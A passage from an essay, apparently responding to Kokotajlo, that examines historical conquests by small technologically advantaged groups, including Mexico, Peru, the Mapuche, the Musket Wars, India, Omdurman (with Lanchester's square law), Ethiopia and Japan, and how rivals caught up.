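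The contribution of the commanders' own abilities is harder to judge. Cortés repeatedly persuaded enemies to join him, and a less clever man might have died in Tlaxcala. But we can't know how the expedition would have gone under someone else, and the conquests do not seem to have depended on one person. Spain kept Peru after Pizarro's Spanish rivals murdered him in 1541, and Portugal kept Goa, Malacca and Hormuz long after Afonso's death.

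### The dispute over disease

Several readers objected that Kokotajlo had left out disease, which they considered the main cause of the conquests. People in the Americas had no immunity to smallpox, measles and other Old World diseases, which killed a large part of the population. Restall also puts epidemics first in his list of five factors, according to the study-guide publisher SuperSummary, and the news outlet ICT reports that he names political rivalries and Spanish steel as well. If disease was the main cause, the conquests are weak evidence of what a small group can do with better weapons.

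In Mexico, smallpox arrived after Cortés had allied with Tlaxcala, entered the capital, seized its ruler and lost the city again, so it cannot explain any of those events. It also killed his allies, and if both native armies lost 40 per cent of their men, the ratio between them stayed the same. But the epidemic did help Cortés by killing a new Aztec ruler within months of his accession, before he could bring wavering cities back under control, and most of the Spaniards seem to have escaped it. In Peru, disease may have helped the Spaniards even more indirectly, by killing an emperor and setting off the war between his sons.

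Kokotajlo accepts that disease played a part but denies that it changes his conclusion. He argues that even if an epidemic cut an American empire's strength by 90 per cent, the survivors would still have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards. Peru had roughly 50,000 to 60,000 people for every man Pizarro took to Cajamarca. If nine-tenths of them had died, there would still have been 5,000 or 6,000 for each of his men.

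One critic replied that power does not shrink in proportion to population, because a state that loses most of its people may also lose its chain of command, its harvest and public trust in its leaders, leaving it barely able to function. Kokotajlo answered that the Black Death killed a huge share of Europeans without any small group of outsiders taking over a kingdom, though he hadn't checked this. Even if he is right, the comparison is imperfect, because no outsiders arrived in medieval Europe with both immunity to the plague and unfamiliar weapons.

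The critics persuaded him to add a caveat that such conquests happen in times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew it after reading three long history books. The caveat seems worth keeping for Peru, where a civil war had just ended. It is less necessary for Mexico, where the Aztecs' enemies had been willing to fight them for decades before the Spanish or smallpox arrived.

Kokotajlo's other reply is that Afonso won without help from disease. The critic answered that Afonso took ports rather than empires. Kokotajlo says this makes no difference, since Afonso still won battles against much larger forces, and Malacca was a city-state with far more people and soldiers than he had. Afonso's victories show that a small force can win battles without an epidemic. But Cortés and Pizarro got millions of people to obey them, which Afonso never attempted.

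Comparing America with Asia cannot show whether disease or European steel and horses mattered more. Europeans conquered large territories where epidemics struck and stayed on the coast where they didn't, which looks like good evidence for disease. But America's long separation from the rest of the world left its people without steel and horses as well as without immunity. A better comparison would be between the American peoples who were conquered and those who faced the same diseases and weapons but did not lose.

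### The Mapuche

The Mapuche of southern Chile come close to this. The Inca empire had failed to conquer most of their land before the Spanish arrived. Pedro de Valdivia, who had served under Pizarro in Peru, founded Santiago in 1541 and then pushed south, building towns and forts. He had the same sort of men, weapons and experience as Pizarro. In December 1553 Mapuche warriors killed him and all the Spaniards with him at Tucapel.

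Their leader was Lautaro, a young man who had spent years as a captive in Valdivia's service, looking after the horses. He had learned that horses were the Spaniards' main advantage and how long they could fight before tiring. According to Spanish chroniclers, he sent his men to attack in separate groups, each withdrawing as the next took its place, until the Spanish horses were exhausted. The Spaniards killed him in 1557, but the war continued.

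The Mapuche had no emperor and lived in small independent communities that united under a chosen leader in wartime. Capturing or killing that leader did not give anyone the right to command the rest, and a treaty with one community did not bind its neighbours. Martín García Óñez de Loyola, who had captured the last Inca ruler in 1572, later became governor of Chile. A Mapuche force surprised and killed him at Curalaba in 1598, and over the next few years the Mapuche destroyed every major Spanish town south of the Biobío River or forced its inhabitants out.

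They also had time to learn. Within a few decades they were breeding horses and fighting as cavalry with long lances, some tipped with captured steel. They chose forests, marshes and steep hills for their battles and dug ditches and pits to stop Spanish charges. The Aztecs had begun to adapt in similar ways, but they had to defend a single city that their enemies could surround.

The Mapuche suffered from European diseases too, and the Spaniards found native allies in Chile as they had elsewhere. Epidemics, steel, horses and native allies therefore did not guarantee conquest. Spain had less reason to persist in southern Chile, which was remote and had far less silver than Mexico and Peru. It still kept an expensive permanent army on the frontier, and in 1641 it made a peace that left the Mapuche in control of most of the land south of the Biobío. They stayed independent until the second half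 of the nineteenth century, when the Chilean army came with modern rifles, railways and the telegraph.

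## New Zealand's Musket Wars: the same people with unequal weapons

In Mexico, Peru and Chile, the two sides differed in weapons, animals, immunity to disease and knowledge of the wider world, so it is hard to say what the weapons alone contributed. Most of these differences were absent in New Zealand's Musket Wars, which Māori tribes fought mostly between 1818 and 1840. The tribes shared ancestors, a language and customs, and had long fought one another with weapons of wood and stone. Then some tribes obtained muskets years before the rest. This is close to a natural experiment, in which circumstances rather than a researcher give one group something that a similar group lacks.

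The muskets did not go to tribes at random, though. Most European ships stopped at the Bay of Islands in the far north, the home of the Ngāpuhi tribe. Hepburn-Roper (2022) argues in *Firearms on the fringe of empire* that this gave Ngāpuhi a near monopoly on the firearms trade. The ships also brought Ngāpuhi iron tools and a market for their potatoes and pigs, so guns were not their only advantage. But their harbour explains their head start without any need to assume they were cleverer than their neighbours.

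### Hongi Hika and the first muskets

The first time Ngāpuhi used muskets in a battle, they lost. In 1807 or 1808 Ngāti Whātua, a neighbouring tribe with only traditional weapons, ambushed them at Moremonui and took advantage of the time Ngāpuhi needed to reload. Hongi Hika, a Ngāpuhi chief in his thirties, lost two brothers and survived by hiding in a swamp. According to Ballara's *Hongi Hika* (1990), later campaigns convinced him that muskets were useful if he had enough of them.

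To get muskets, Hongi needed ships to visit. In 1814 he went to Sydney, where he encouraged the chaplain Samuel Marsden to set up a mission at the Bay of Islands. Hongi then protected the missionaries and visiting sailors from his own people. The missionaries refused to sell muskets, but once captains knew the harbour was safe, more ships came, and their crews would trade guns for food. Keane, in *Musket wars*, puts the price of a musket in 1820 at 200 baskets of potatoes or up to 15 pigs. Ballara mentions accounts that some of Hongi's people starved while others were still selling pork and potatoes.

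In 1818 Hongi and another chief, Te Morenga, led separate expeditions south. Bentley (1997), in *Tribal Guns, Tribal Gunners*, reports that Te Morenga had 800 men but only 35 muskets. So few guns could not have killed many people, but they caused terror. Bentley quotes a warrior whose party raided towards Cook Strait in 1819 with just four guns. When the defenders of a fort climbed their towers to throw stones and pull faces, three marksmen shot them down, and the people inside took the noise and smoke for the work of a god.

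The expeditions of 1818 reputedly brought back about 2,000 prisoners. Hongi put captives to work growing potatoes and preparing flax, which he traded for more muskets, so each successful raid helped arm the next. By 1820 European visitors estimated there were 500 muskets at the Bay of Islands.

That year Hongi sailed to England with the missionary Thomas Kendall and a younger chief, Waikato. They helped a Cambridge professor compile a Māori dictionary and met King George IV, who gave Hongi a suit of armour, but Hongi was more interested in guns. On the way home in 1821 he stopped in Sydney and traded most of his gifts for 300 muskets, according to NZHistory's *Hongi Hika*, a page on the New Zealand government's history website. Estimates of the number of guns at the Bay that year range from 1,000 to 2,000. Most were cheap trade guns from whaling ships.

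### The campaigns of 1821 to 1825

Hongi now led combined expeditions of northern tribes. In 1821 he attacked Ngāti Pāoa at Mauinaina, in what is now Auckland, and then Ngāti Maru near Thames. The next year he took Mātakitaki, a fort of the Waikato tribes, where many people died in a panicked rush to escape the shooting. In 1823 his men hauled their canoes overland for 12 days to reach Te Arawa on an island in Lake Rotorua, and defeated them too.

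Ngāti Pāoa had about 100 muskets to Hongi's 1,000, and Te Arawa reputedly had one. The first two numbers are only a rough guide, because Bentley takes them from the French explorer Dumont d'Urville, who did not see the battle.

These were still hard battles. The British army's standard musket was accurate to about 75 metres and misfired about three times in ten, and Bentley thinks the trade guns were worse. Ngāpuhi had to shoot the Ngāti Pāoa chief four times to kill him. Both Ngāti Pāoa and Te Arawa charged through the gunfire and at first forced Ngāpuhi back. Hongi responded with the flying wedge, a traditional Māori formation. His men stepped out of it to shoot and retreated into it when the enemy charged. Bentley credits this tactic with saving Ngāpuhi from near defeat in both battles. But their opponents fought in the same tradition, so the formation alone is unlikely to explain who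 won. Hongi had the advantage of combining it with hundreds of guns.

In 1825 Hongi Hika led Ngāpuhi against Ngāti Whātua in a major battle at Te Ika-a-ranganui and won decisively. Ngāti Whātua had beaten Ngāpuhi earlier, at Moremonui, when Ngāpuhi had only a few muskets and little practice in using them. The comparison suggests that a new weapon may give little advantage until people have enough of it and have learned how to fight with it.

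### How many died, and why

Some accounts say that 1,000 Ngāti Whātua died at Te Ika-a-ranganui, but Hongi himself said 100. Estimates for the wars as a whole are just as uncertain. Keane thinks about 20,000 people probably died from direct and indirect causes, but notes that the actual number is unknown. NZHistory suggests that the wars, fought among a population of perhaps 100,000, may have killed more people than the 18,000 New Zealanders who died in the First World War.

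Early writers claimed as many as 60,000 to 80,000 deaths. The historian Angela Ballara rejects these claims in her book *Taua* ("war party"). Rawiri Taonui's review in *New Zealand Books* gives some of her evidence. Later writers inflated the death toll of one battle from about 60 to 1,000. They also assumed that the inhabitants of empty districts had died, when people had often taken refuge elsewhere and later returned.

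Ballara also disputes the name "musket wars". She argues that war was already an ordinary part of Māori politics, a last resort when groups could not settle an offence peacefully. Most of these wars continued existing quarrels, and she thinks tribes would have fought most of them even without muskets. Long-distance expeditions were not new either, and at least two tribes made them with relatively few muskets. But *The Earlier Musket Wars*, on newzealandwars.co.nz, quotes her as accepting that muskets "certainly had an accelerating effect".

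Taonui admires the book but suspects it underrates muskets, particularly when only one side had them. Māori paid enormous prices for guns, which suggests they thought the advantage was large.

Ballara and another historian, James Belich, think potatoes contributed more to the bloodshed than muskets did. The traditional crop was kūmara, a sweet potato that only men could grow because of the rituals involved. Women and slaves could grow ordinary potatoes, which left men free to fight for longer. Potatoes also produced more food per hectare, and Māori could use the surplus to feed war parties on long journeys or trade it for guns.

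Much of this dispute is about why tribes fought and how often. The group-level comparison depends more on who won, and the argument that muskets mattered is stronger on that question. Both sides had the same customs, so custom cannot explain why Hongi succeeded in taking revenge on Ngāti Whātua, though it can explain why he wanted to. Potatoes may explain part of his success, since they fed his armies and were traded for his guns. But a larger army with only clubs would not have spread the same panic, which Ballara herself says contributed much to Ngāpuhi victories.

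### The Chatham Islands

The most one-sided conquest of the period was on Rēkohu, the largest of the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of the mainland. Its people, the Moriori, share Polynesian ancestors with Māori but had lived apart from them for centuries. After early bloodshed on the islands, an ancestor named Nunuku-whenua had banned killing, and Moriori still obeyed the ban.

In late 1835 about 900 people from two mainland tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, arrived on a British ship. Te Tari Whakatau, the government office that handles Māori and Moriori historical claims, reports that they had heard the islands were good for settlement and expected little resistance. Moriori welcomed and fed them. As the newcomers spread across the land, some Moriori wanted to fight, but the elders Torea and Tapata urged them to obey Nunuku's law. After the Moriori returned to their villages,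 the newcomers attacked. They killed about 300 people according to Māori accounts, or one-sixth of the population, and enslaved the rest. By 1862 only about 160 Moriori were left, according to Newshub's *Moriori* (2019), so most of the decline came during the years of slavery.

Ngāti Mutunga o Wharekauri, who descend from the invaders, dispute parts of this history and objected to the historical account in a 2021 law that settled Moriori claims. The New Zealand parliamentary committee's report on the *Moriori Claims Settlement Bill* defends the account as an accurate summary of facts that Moriori and the Crown had agreed on.

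Technology clearly helped the invaders. They needed a European ship to move so many people across the ocean, and they came from a mainland where muskets were common. They also had recent experience of war, which Moriori lacked. Waikato invaded their home region of Taranaki in 1826 and drove several groups south, and Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama later became allies of Ngāti Toa, one of the most successful tribes in the wars.

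However, the guns may not have decided the outcome. Moriori outnumbered the newcomers almost two to one, according to the national encyclopedia Te Ara, but they did not fight back. Even with only clubs, 900 determined invaders could probably have conquered people who would not defend themselves. If Moriori had attacked first, they might have won or at least forced a negotiation, since an ambush had beaten men with muskets at Moremonui. They might also have lost badly, as Te Arawa did. Because no battle took place, we cannot tell how much the muskets mattered.

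Nunuku's law had worked for centuries because everyone on the islands kept it. It gave no protection against outsiders who did not, and may have attracted them, since they came partly because they expected little resistance. Rēkohu therefore differs from the mainland Musket Wars, in which similar people had unequal weapons, because the two sides there also differed in experience and institutions.

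### How rivals caught up

Tribes without muskets reacted to Hongi's raids by trying to buy their own. They had potatoes and pigs to sell, and from the late 1820s European traders also wanted flax, which grew in many places that whaling ships seldom visited. Preparing the flax took a great deal of labour, and on the west coast in 1832 a good musket cost about 350 kilograms of it.

Traders met the demand by shipping 2,120 muskets from Sydney to New Zealand between January and mid-August 1830, and another 5,888 between January and early December 1831. Firearms and their accessories made up about 68 per cent of the value of Sydney's exports to Māori in 1831. Hepburn-Roper counts more than 18,000 muskets for the 1830s, roughly one for every five or six people in the country.

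Tribes also changed their forts. Keane describes the new "gunfighter pā" (a pā is a fortified settlement), which had two fences. The outer fence slowed attackers at close range while defenders in a trench fired through the inner one. Later builders angled the walls so that defenders could shoot attackers from the side, and hung bundles of green flax to deaden musket balls.

The table follows Ngāpuhi through these changes, using Keane's account of the battles and Bentley's of the guns.

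| Year | Opponents | Balance of guns | Result for Ngāpuhi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1807 or 1808 | Ngāti Whātua | Ngāpuhi had some, opponents none | Defeat |
| 1821 | Ngāti Pāoa | About 1,000 to 100 | Victory |
| 1823 | Te Arawa | Opponents reputedly had one | Victory |
| 1828 | Ngāti Pāoa and Ngāti Tipa of Waikato | Southern tribes were acquiring more | Defeat |
| 1831 | Ngāti Hauā and Ngāi Te Rangi | Opponents fully armed | Defeat |
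| 1832 | Waikato | Opponents fully armed | Defeat |

The results after 1823 fit the idea that Ngāpuhi's success depended on having more guns, but Hongi's death complicates this. A musket ball passed through his chest in 1827, and he died of the wound in March 1828. Keane writes that Ngāpuhi could no longer raise the large armies that Hongi had inspired. Hongi's power was mostly granted by warriors who chose to follow him, and it was already fading. Ballara reports that in Hongi's last year some of his own people called him "an old woman".

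His death cannot fully explain this, because the same thing happened to other tribes. Ngāti Toa, under their chief Te Rauparaha, conquered much of the South Island until the local Ngāi Tahu obtained muskets and became much harder to fight. Waikato, who had become one of the strongest tribes, failed to take two forts in Taranaki in the early 1830s. Most tribes were heavily armed by then, and NZHistory's *End of the wars* describes rivals looking for ways to make peace without losing face. They were also tired of war, their economies could not sustain it, and missionaries had gained influence.

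Ngāpuhi's lead therefore lasted about ten years, from the raids of 1818 to the defeat of 1828, and was largest between 1821 and 1825. Some of its effects lasted much longer, because the wars had redrawn tribal boundaries and the Native Land Court later recognised them as they stood in 1840.

The lead ended mainly because of diffusion, the spread of a technology from those who first have it to others, including rivals. Muskets spread quickly because their makers and sellers were not fighting in the wars and would trade with anyone. When the Aztecs captured a Spanish cannon, they had no such supplier and could not find powder for it. Hongi might have slowed the trade by occupying the coasts where his rivals met European ships, but Ballara writes that he made no effort to hold the land of those he defeated. The survivors could go home, grow flax and potatoes, and buy guns from the same traders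 who supplied him.

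## Britain in India and Sudan, and the rivals that caught up

Britain kept its lead over most of the world for much longer than Ngāpuhi kept theirs. Patel thinks inventors like Trevithick helped Britain outcompete "backwards principalities", but the dates of its largest conquest, India, fit this account badly. The East India Company, a London trading firm with its own army, took control of Bengal between 1757 and 1765. In September 1803, five months before Trevithick's locomotive hauled its load of iron, the Company won one of its hardest battles against the Marathas, the strongest power left in India.

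### A trading company takes Bengal

The Mughal empire ruled most of India in 1700, but by the 1750s its provincial governors were behaving like independent kings. Their armies had muskets and cannon, as the British East India Company's did. The Europeans' main advantage at first was drill. In 1746, near Madras, a French force of about a thousand men, most of them Indian, beat perhaps 10,000 soldiers of the nawab (governor) of the Carnatic with disciplined volleys and a bayonet charge. The Company soon trained Indian infantry, called sepoys, in the same way.

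At Plassey in June 1757, Robert Clive had about 3,000 men, roughly 2,100 of them sepoys. Siraj ud-Daulah, the nawab of Bengal, had about 50,000 men and far more cannon. But Clive had secretly agreed to put one of the nawab's commanders, Mir Jafar, on the throne, and Bengal's richest bankers, the Jagat Seth family, had joined the plot. Mir Jafar and the other conspirators commanded most of the nawab's army, and they kept it out of the fighting. Rain also soaked the nawab's gunpowder, while the Company's gunners had covered theirs. Only about 20 of the Company's men died.

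The Company had to fight much harder at Buxar in 1764. About 7,000 of its soldiers, most of them Indian, beat perhaps 40,000 men from the combined armies of the Mughal emperor, the ruler of Awadh and a deposed nawab of Bengal. More than 800 of the Company's men were killed or wounded. The next year the emperor gave the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and its neighbouring provinces, where at least 20 million people lived. He had little choice, but his name still carried authority, so this was a clear case of granted power.

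These taxes paid for an army that grew from about 18,000 men in 1763 to about 155,000 in 1805, most of them Indian. The Company paid its sepoys more regularly than most Indian rulers paid their troops, which made them less likely to mutiny or desert. Indian bankers lent it money because it had a steady income and usually repaid its debts. It also formed subsidiary alliances, in which an Indian ruler paid for Company troops to protect him and gave up an independent foreign policy. If he fell behind on payments, the Company often took land instead.

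### Mysore and the Marathas

"Backwards" is a poor description of some of the Company's opponents, such as Mysore in southern India. Its rulers, Haidar Ali and his son Tipu Sultan, had European-style infantry, good artillery, and iron-cased rockets that flew further than any in Europe. In 1780 they destroyed a Company force of nearly 4,000 men at Pollilur. The British later studied captured Mysore rockets and made their own.

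The Company could lose an army like this and use Bengal's taxes to raise another. It also found allies among Mysore's neighbours. In the war of 1790–92 it fought alongside the Marathas and the Nizam of Hyderabad, and Tipu had to give up half his territory. In 1799 the Company and Hyderabad attacked again, stormed his capital and killed him.

The Marathas, a confederacy of ruling families in western and central India, had also copied European methods. From the 1780s the Sindhia family hired European officers to train its infantry and made cannon in its own foundries. At Assaye in 1803, Arthur Wellesley, later the Duke of Wellington, attacked with about 4,500 regular troops and some allied cavalry. The Sindhias and their ally had more than 10,000 European-trained infantry, tens of thousands of other soldiers and about 100 guns. Wellesley won, but lost over 1,500 men killed or wounded, about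 a third of his regulars.

The Company had also weakened Sindhia's army by offering pay to British officers who left it, and many did. Another Maratha leader, Holkar, stayed out of the war and fought the Company separately in 1804. The Company defeated the remaining Maratha powers in 1817–18, which left the Sikh state in Punjab as its only major rival in India.

Indian rulers copied the East India Company's weapons and drill within a few decades, but still lost. They found it harder to match its finances and continuity. A disputed succession could split an Indian state, whereas the Company just appointed another governor. British inventiveness helped somewhat, especially through the ships that brought men and silver and kept French reinforcements away. But the Company won mostly by organising Indian soldiers, taxpayers and lenders. It began as a firm competing for trade and was governing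 millions of people within a decade of Plassey, so commercial competition can lead to conquest.

### Omdurman

Patel's explanation fits Sudan better, because there Britain used the products of a century of industry. In the 1880s a religious leader who called himself the Mahdi led a revolt against Egyptian rule. In 1883 his followers destroyed an Egyptian army commanded by a British officer, William Hicks, even though it had modern rifles and artillery. They took Khartoum in 1885. In 1896 Herbert Kitchener began a slow advance up the Nile against the Mahdi's successor, the Khalifa Abdallahi.

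Winston Churchill fought as a young cavalry officer at Omdurman, the campaign's last battle, on 2 September 1898. In *The River War*, he puts the Mahdist army at 50,000, while other estimates go as low as 35,000.

| | Kitchener's army | Mahdist army |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 8,200 British, 17,600 Egyptian and Sudanese | 35,000 to 50,000 |
| Main weapons | Breech-loading rifles, 80 guns, 44 Maxim machine guns | Spears, swords, older rifles, a few guns |
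| Killed | 48 | About 12,000 |
| Wounded | 382 | About 13,000 |

The guns and Maxims include those on the river gunboats, one of which sank on the way.

Kitchener could bring these weapons so far into Africa because his engineers had built a railway across the Nubian Desert that bypassed a great bend in the Nile. The railway carried three new gunboats in sections, which workers assembled beyond the worst rapids. For the final advance the army took food for 21 days, with two days' worth carried by the soldiers and the rest by boat. The army also had more than 7,000 horses, mules, camels and donkeys.

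At dawn the Khalifa sent about 14,000 men across an open plain towards Kitchener's line, which stood behind a thorn hedge with its back to the river. Artillery opened fire on them at about 3,000 yards. They got no closer than about 800 yards to the British, who had magazine rifles, and about 300 yards to Kitchener's Sudanese battalions, who had single-shot Martini-Henrys. By eight o'clock more than 2,000 of the attackers were dead.

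Kitchener then set off for the city, and his rear brigade, under Hector MacDonald, became separated from the rest. The Khalifa's reserve of 15,000 attacked it from one side, and another large force attacked from the north, but only after the reserve had begun to give way. Churchill thought the brigade's position would have been almost hopeless if both attacks had come together, but that Kitchener's army would still have won the battle.

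### Lanchester's square law

The Mahdists had up to twice as many men as Kitchener, and we can calculate how much better his soldiers had to be to make up for that using an equation from *Aircraft in Warfare*, by the engineer Lanchester (1916). Lanchester wanted to explain why concentrating forces matters so much in modern war. He reasoned that men with swords usually fight one against one, so extra soldiers mostly wait behind the line, whereas men with rifles can all fire at once, and several can aim at the same enemy.

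Suppose a Blue army has *B* soldiers, each of whom puts *b* enemies out of action per minute, and a Red army has *R* soldiers, each of whom puts *r* out of action. Then

Blue's losses per minute = *rR*
Red's losses per minute = *bB*.

When *B* falls by a small amount, *B*² falls by about 2*B* times that amount. So *bB*² falls by 2*bB* × *rR* per minute, and *rR*² falls by 2*rR* × *bB*, which is the same. The difference between *bB*² and *rR*² therefore stays constant throughout the battle, and the side that starts with the larger value still has soldiers left when the other has none. This gives Lanchester's square law:

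fighting strength = effectiveness per soldier × (number of soldiers)².

Under Lanchester's law, an army outnumbered two to one needs soldiers four times as effective to draw. Lanchester explains why with machine-gunners who can each do as much damage as 16 riflemen. Replacing 1,000 riflemen takes 250 of these gunners, not the 63 or so one might expect. The enemy aims at each gunner the fire it would otherwise spread over four riflemen, so each gunner lasts only a quarter as long and does the work of four riflemen instead of 16.

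Dividing an army also weakens it. If 1,000 Blue soldiers meet 1,000 equally good Red soldiers, neither side has an advantage. But if Blue can fight 500 Red soldiers first and the other 500 afterwards, it destroys both halves and loses only 293 men.

At Omdurman, 25,800 men faced up to 50,000. The Mahdists had 1.94 times as many, so Kitchener's men needed to be about 3.8 times as effective to draw. We can also use the casualties to estimate how effective they were. Kitchener's 430 dead and wounded left him with 25,370 men, and the Mahdists' 25,000 left them with half their army. Since *bB*² and *rR*² fall by the same amount, the effectiveness of each of Kitchener's men relative to a Mahdist was

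(50,000² − 25,000²) / (25,800² − 25,370²) ≈ 85.

If the Mahdist army had only 35,000 men, the ratio is about 51. Either way, Kitchener had far more firepower than he needed to make up for his smaller numbers.

The ratio would have been different elsewhere. A spear is useless at 800 yards, so in most of the fighting the Mahdists could do little damage however many of them there were. But the 21st Lancers fought them at close quarters. Fewer than 400 lancers charged what looked like a small force and ran into about 2,700 men in a dry watercourse. Within two minutes, 70 of the lancers were dead or wounded. The regiment made up about 1.5 per cent of the army but suffered about a sixth of its casualties. The lancers then dismounted and drove the enemy away with carbines.

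The law also assumes that everyone fights at the same time and can aim at individual enemies. The Khalifa's army attacked in groups of roughly 15,000, 15,000 and 20,000. Adding the squares of these numbers gives about a third of the strength of 50,000 men fighting together, so Kitchener needed an advantage of only about 1.3 to draw against the groups one after another. Shells complicate the calculation because they hit more people when they burst over a denser crowd. Lanchester worked out that when both sides fire at an area instead of at individuals, strength is proportional to numbers, not their square.

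He acknowledges that his equations leave out morale, leadership and training. They also leave out the choice of where and when to fight. Five months earlier, at the Atbara River, Kitchener's troops had to storm trenches behind a thorn fence. They suffered more than 550 casualties, more than at Omdurman, against a much smaller army. The Khalifa could have made Kitchener attack defended positions again, in the streets of the capital. He could also have attacked at night, when Kitchener's troops could not have opened fire beyond 400 yards. Churchill writes that a few hundred riflemen and some field guns could have blocked the narrow gorge at Shabluka, but the Mahdists had abandoned their forts there. He thinks the Khalifa's plan was ingenious, except that the Khalifa badly underestimated modern weapons.

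At Plassey, the law would have required Clive's soldiers to be nearly 280 times as effective as the nawab's, which is implausible. Most of the nawab's men never fought, so the equation shouldn't count them.

Local soldiers were important at Omdurman too. About two-thirds of Kitchener's army was Egyptian or Sudanese, and some of the Sudanese had fought for the Khalifa until Kitchener captured them at the Atbara. Another 2,500 men from tribes that opposed the Khalifa marched up the other bank of the Nile. The Khalifa escaped, but a British-led force killed him in November 1899. Britain then governed Sudan, officially together with Egypt, until 1956.

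### Ethiopia buys rifles

Two years before Omdurman, the Ethiopians had beaten a European army. They had learned in 1868 what modern rifles could do, when a British expedition came to free hostages held by Emperor Tewodros. Tewodros had made European craftsmen cast mortars for him, but the British breech-loaders killed hundreds of his soldiers, while only about 20 of the British were wounded. The British then left without trying to rule the country.

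Yohannes IV, a later Ethiopian emperor, received modern weapons from the British in return for helping their expedition, and captured thousands of rifles when he defeated two Egyptian invasions in 1875 and 1876. His successor, Menelik II, bought many more, largely from French traders on the Red Sea coast. Italy also supplied him with rifles because it hoped to make him a dependent ally. European governments competed for influence in the region, so when one refused to sell, another might agree.

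Menelik paid for his weapons with ivory, gold, coffee and taxes, much of which came from lands he had conquered to the south with his new rifles. These conquests were often brutal, and many of the people he subdued had few guns. As in New Zealand, early victories let the winners buy more weapons.

In 1889 Menelik signed a treaty with Italy. The Italian version required him to conduct his foreign relations through Italy, while the Amharic version only allowed him to. Menelik rejected the Italian claim, and Italy invaded from its colony in Eritrea. In 1895 he called on the whole country to fight, and lords from nearly every region brought their own troops. Lords had long owed soldiers in return for land or office, but Menelik also had to persuade powerful rivals, especially in the northern region of Tigray, to accept him as emperor.

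By early 1896 Menelik had about 100,000 men near Adwa, perhaps 80,000 of them with firearms, and some modern mountain guns. Oreste Baratieri, the Italian commander, had about 17,700 men, including some 7,000 Eritreans, and 56 guns. Both armies were running out of food, and Menelik might have had to send his army home within days. But the Italian government was pressing Baratieri for a victory, so he advanced during the night of 29 February. His brigades lost contact in the mountains, partly because his map was wrong, and the Ethiopians attacked them one at a time. About 6,000 soldiers on the Italian side died and about 3,000 were captured. Estimates of Ethiopian deaths range from 4,000 to 7,000.

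Under the square law, Baratieri's soldiers would have had to be about 20 times as effective as Menelik's riflemen, even if his brigades had stayed together. Kitchener's troops had a larger advantage than that at Omdurman, mainly because most of their enemies could not shoot back at long range. At Adwa both sides had breech-loading rifles. Ethiopia had gone from mortars and spears to these rifles in only 28 years. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence later in 1896.

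### Japan learns to make its own

Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived near Tokyo in July 1853 with four warships, two of them steamers, and demanded that Japan open its ports. Japan's rulers had restricted contact with the West for more than two centuries. They knew their coastal guns could not stop such a fleet, and signed a treaty the next year.

But Japanese scholars had already learned about Western science through Dutch books, and engineers in the domain of Saga had used one of these books to build a furnace and cast iron cannon before Perry came. Many boys, and some girls, could read. From 1855 Dutch officers taught navigation and gunnery at a new naval school in Nagasaki. The domains of Satsuma and Chōshū fought Western warships in the 1860s, lost, and then bought rifles and steamships from Western merchants. The two domains used these weapons and ships to help overthrow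 the shogun, Japan's military ruler, and set up a new government under the emperor in 1868.

In 1871 Japan's new government abolished the domains, which had kept their own armies. It introduced compulsory schooling in 1872, then conscription and a national land tax in 1873. The tax, paid in money, gave the government a predictable income for arsenals, shipyards and railways. The government also sent senior officials to study institutions in America and Europe, and hired thousands of foreign engineers, teachers and military instructors, whom it gradually replaced with Japanese graduates.

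Japan's defeat of China in 1894–95 suggests that these institutions mattered at least as much as the weapons. China had bought two German-built battleships that were larger and better armoured than any Japanese ship. But its regional fleets did not fight together, and its gunners were short of good shells. Japan used the money China had to pay after the war to help expand its forces.

Even then, Japan still bought some of its weapons abroad. British yards built all six of the battleships it had when it went to war with Russia in 1904, and foreign investors lent it much of the money for the war. But its army used Japanese-made rifles, and its navy used shells filled with an explosive that Japanese chemists had developed from a French one. On land it won battles at Port Arthur and Mukden with heavy casualties, but by 1905 it had nearly run out of trained officers and money.

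At Tsushima in May 1905, 52 years after giving in to four American ships, Japan defeated a Russian fleet that had sailed halfway round the world from the Baltic. Each side had 12 large armoured ships in its main battle line. Lanchester thought his law suited naval battles especially well, because gunners aim at individual ships and many can fire at the same one. With equal numbers, it predicts a draw if the ships and crews are equally good. But the Russians lost most of their fleet and about 5,000 men, while the Japanese lost three torpedo boats and 117 men. Japan's ships were faster, and its crews were rested and had practised their gunnery far more.

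### When a lead became rule

Much better weapons helped Britain conquer Sudan, but the East India Company conquered most of India with only a small advantage in weapons. In both conquests, the attacker could pay and supply a large army made up mostly of people from the region. Britain also had a reason to stay in both places. In Ethiopia in 1868, it had local help and much better weapons, but it left because it only wanted to free the hostages.

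Rivals caught up when they had someone to buy from, something to sell, and a government that could turn purchases into an army. Menelik and the Japanese had all three. The Khalifa had 13 years to catch up after he took power, but his enemies controlled the routes to most potential suppliers, and he had few people who could make modern weapons. Churchill repeats a story from British spies that the Khalifa ordered an old boiler filled with gunpowder for use as a mine in the Nile, but it exploded early and destroyed his own steamer. The story goes on that the official in charge of the next mine secretly wet the powder before laying it, and that the Khalifa rewarded him for getting the mine laid.

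Countries also need time without an invasion to copy a rival. Western governments forced unfavourable treaties on Japan but did not try to occupy it, partly because trade gave them most of what they wanted. Indian rulers had to improve their armies while fighting the British, who were already collecting Bengal's taxes.

Buying weapons protected Ethiopia for less time than learning to make them protected Japan. Italy invaded Ethiopia again in 1935 with hundreds of aircraft and poison gas. The Ethiopian army had hardly any aircraft or modern artillery, and Italy took the capital in seven months. By then Japan had been an imperial power for decades. It had taken Taiwan in 1895 and annexed Korea in 1910, using weapons and methods it had recently learned from others.

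## What the historical cases share and where they differ

The table compares ten of the contests from the invader's side. "Displacement" means the invaders took the land and killed, enslaved or drove out most of the people on it, while "rule" means they governed people who stayed. "Limited control" covers captured ports and unequal treaties.

| Contest | Technology gap | Numbers | Local allies | Role of disease | Secure base | Time before rivals copied | Outcome |
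|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, 1519–21 | Large | About 1,000 Spaniards, 60,000 or more allies | Tlaxcala and others | Some | Cuba and Spain | Not in time | Rule |
| Peru, 1532–72 | Large | 168 men at Cajamarca, in an empire of millions | Huascar's supporters, Huanca | Some, indirect | Spain and its colonies | Not in time | Rule |
| Indian Ocean ports, 1510–15 | Large at sea, small on land | About 1,000 men | Timoji at Goa | Little | Portugal and its fleet | Rivals already had cannon | Limited control |
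| Southern Chile, 1541–1641 | Large at first | Outnumbered | Some | Some | Peru | A few decades | Failure |
| Ngāpuhi raids, 1818–28 | Large until about 1825 | Unclear | Other northern tribes | Little | Bay of Islands | About ten years | Temporary displacement |
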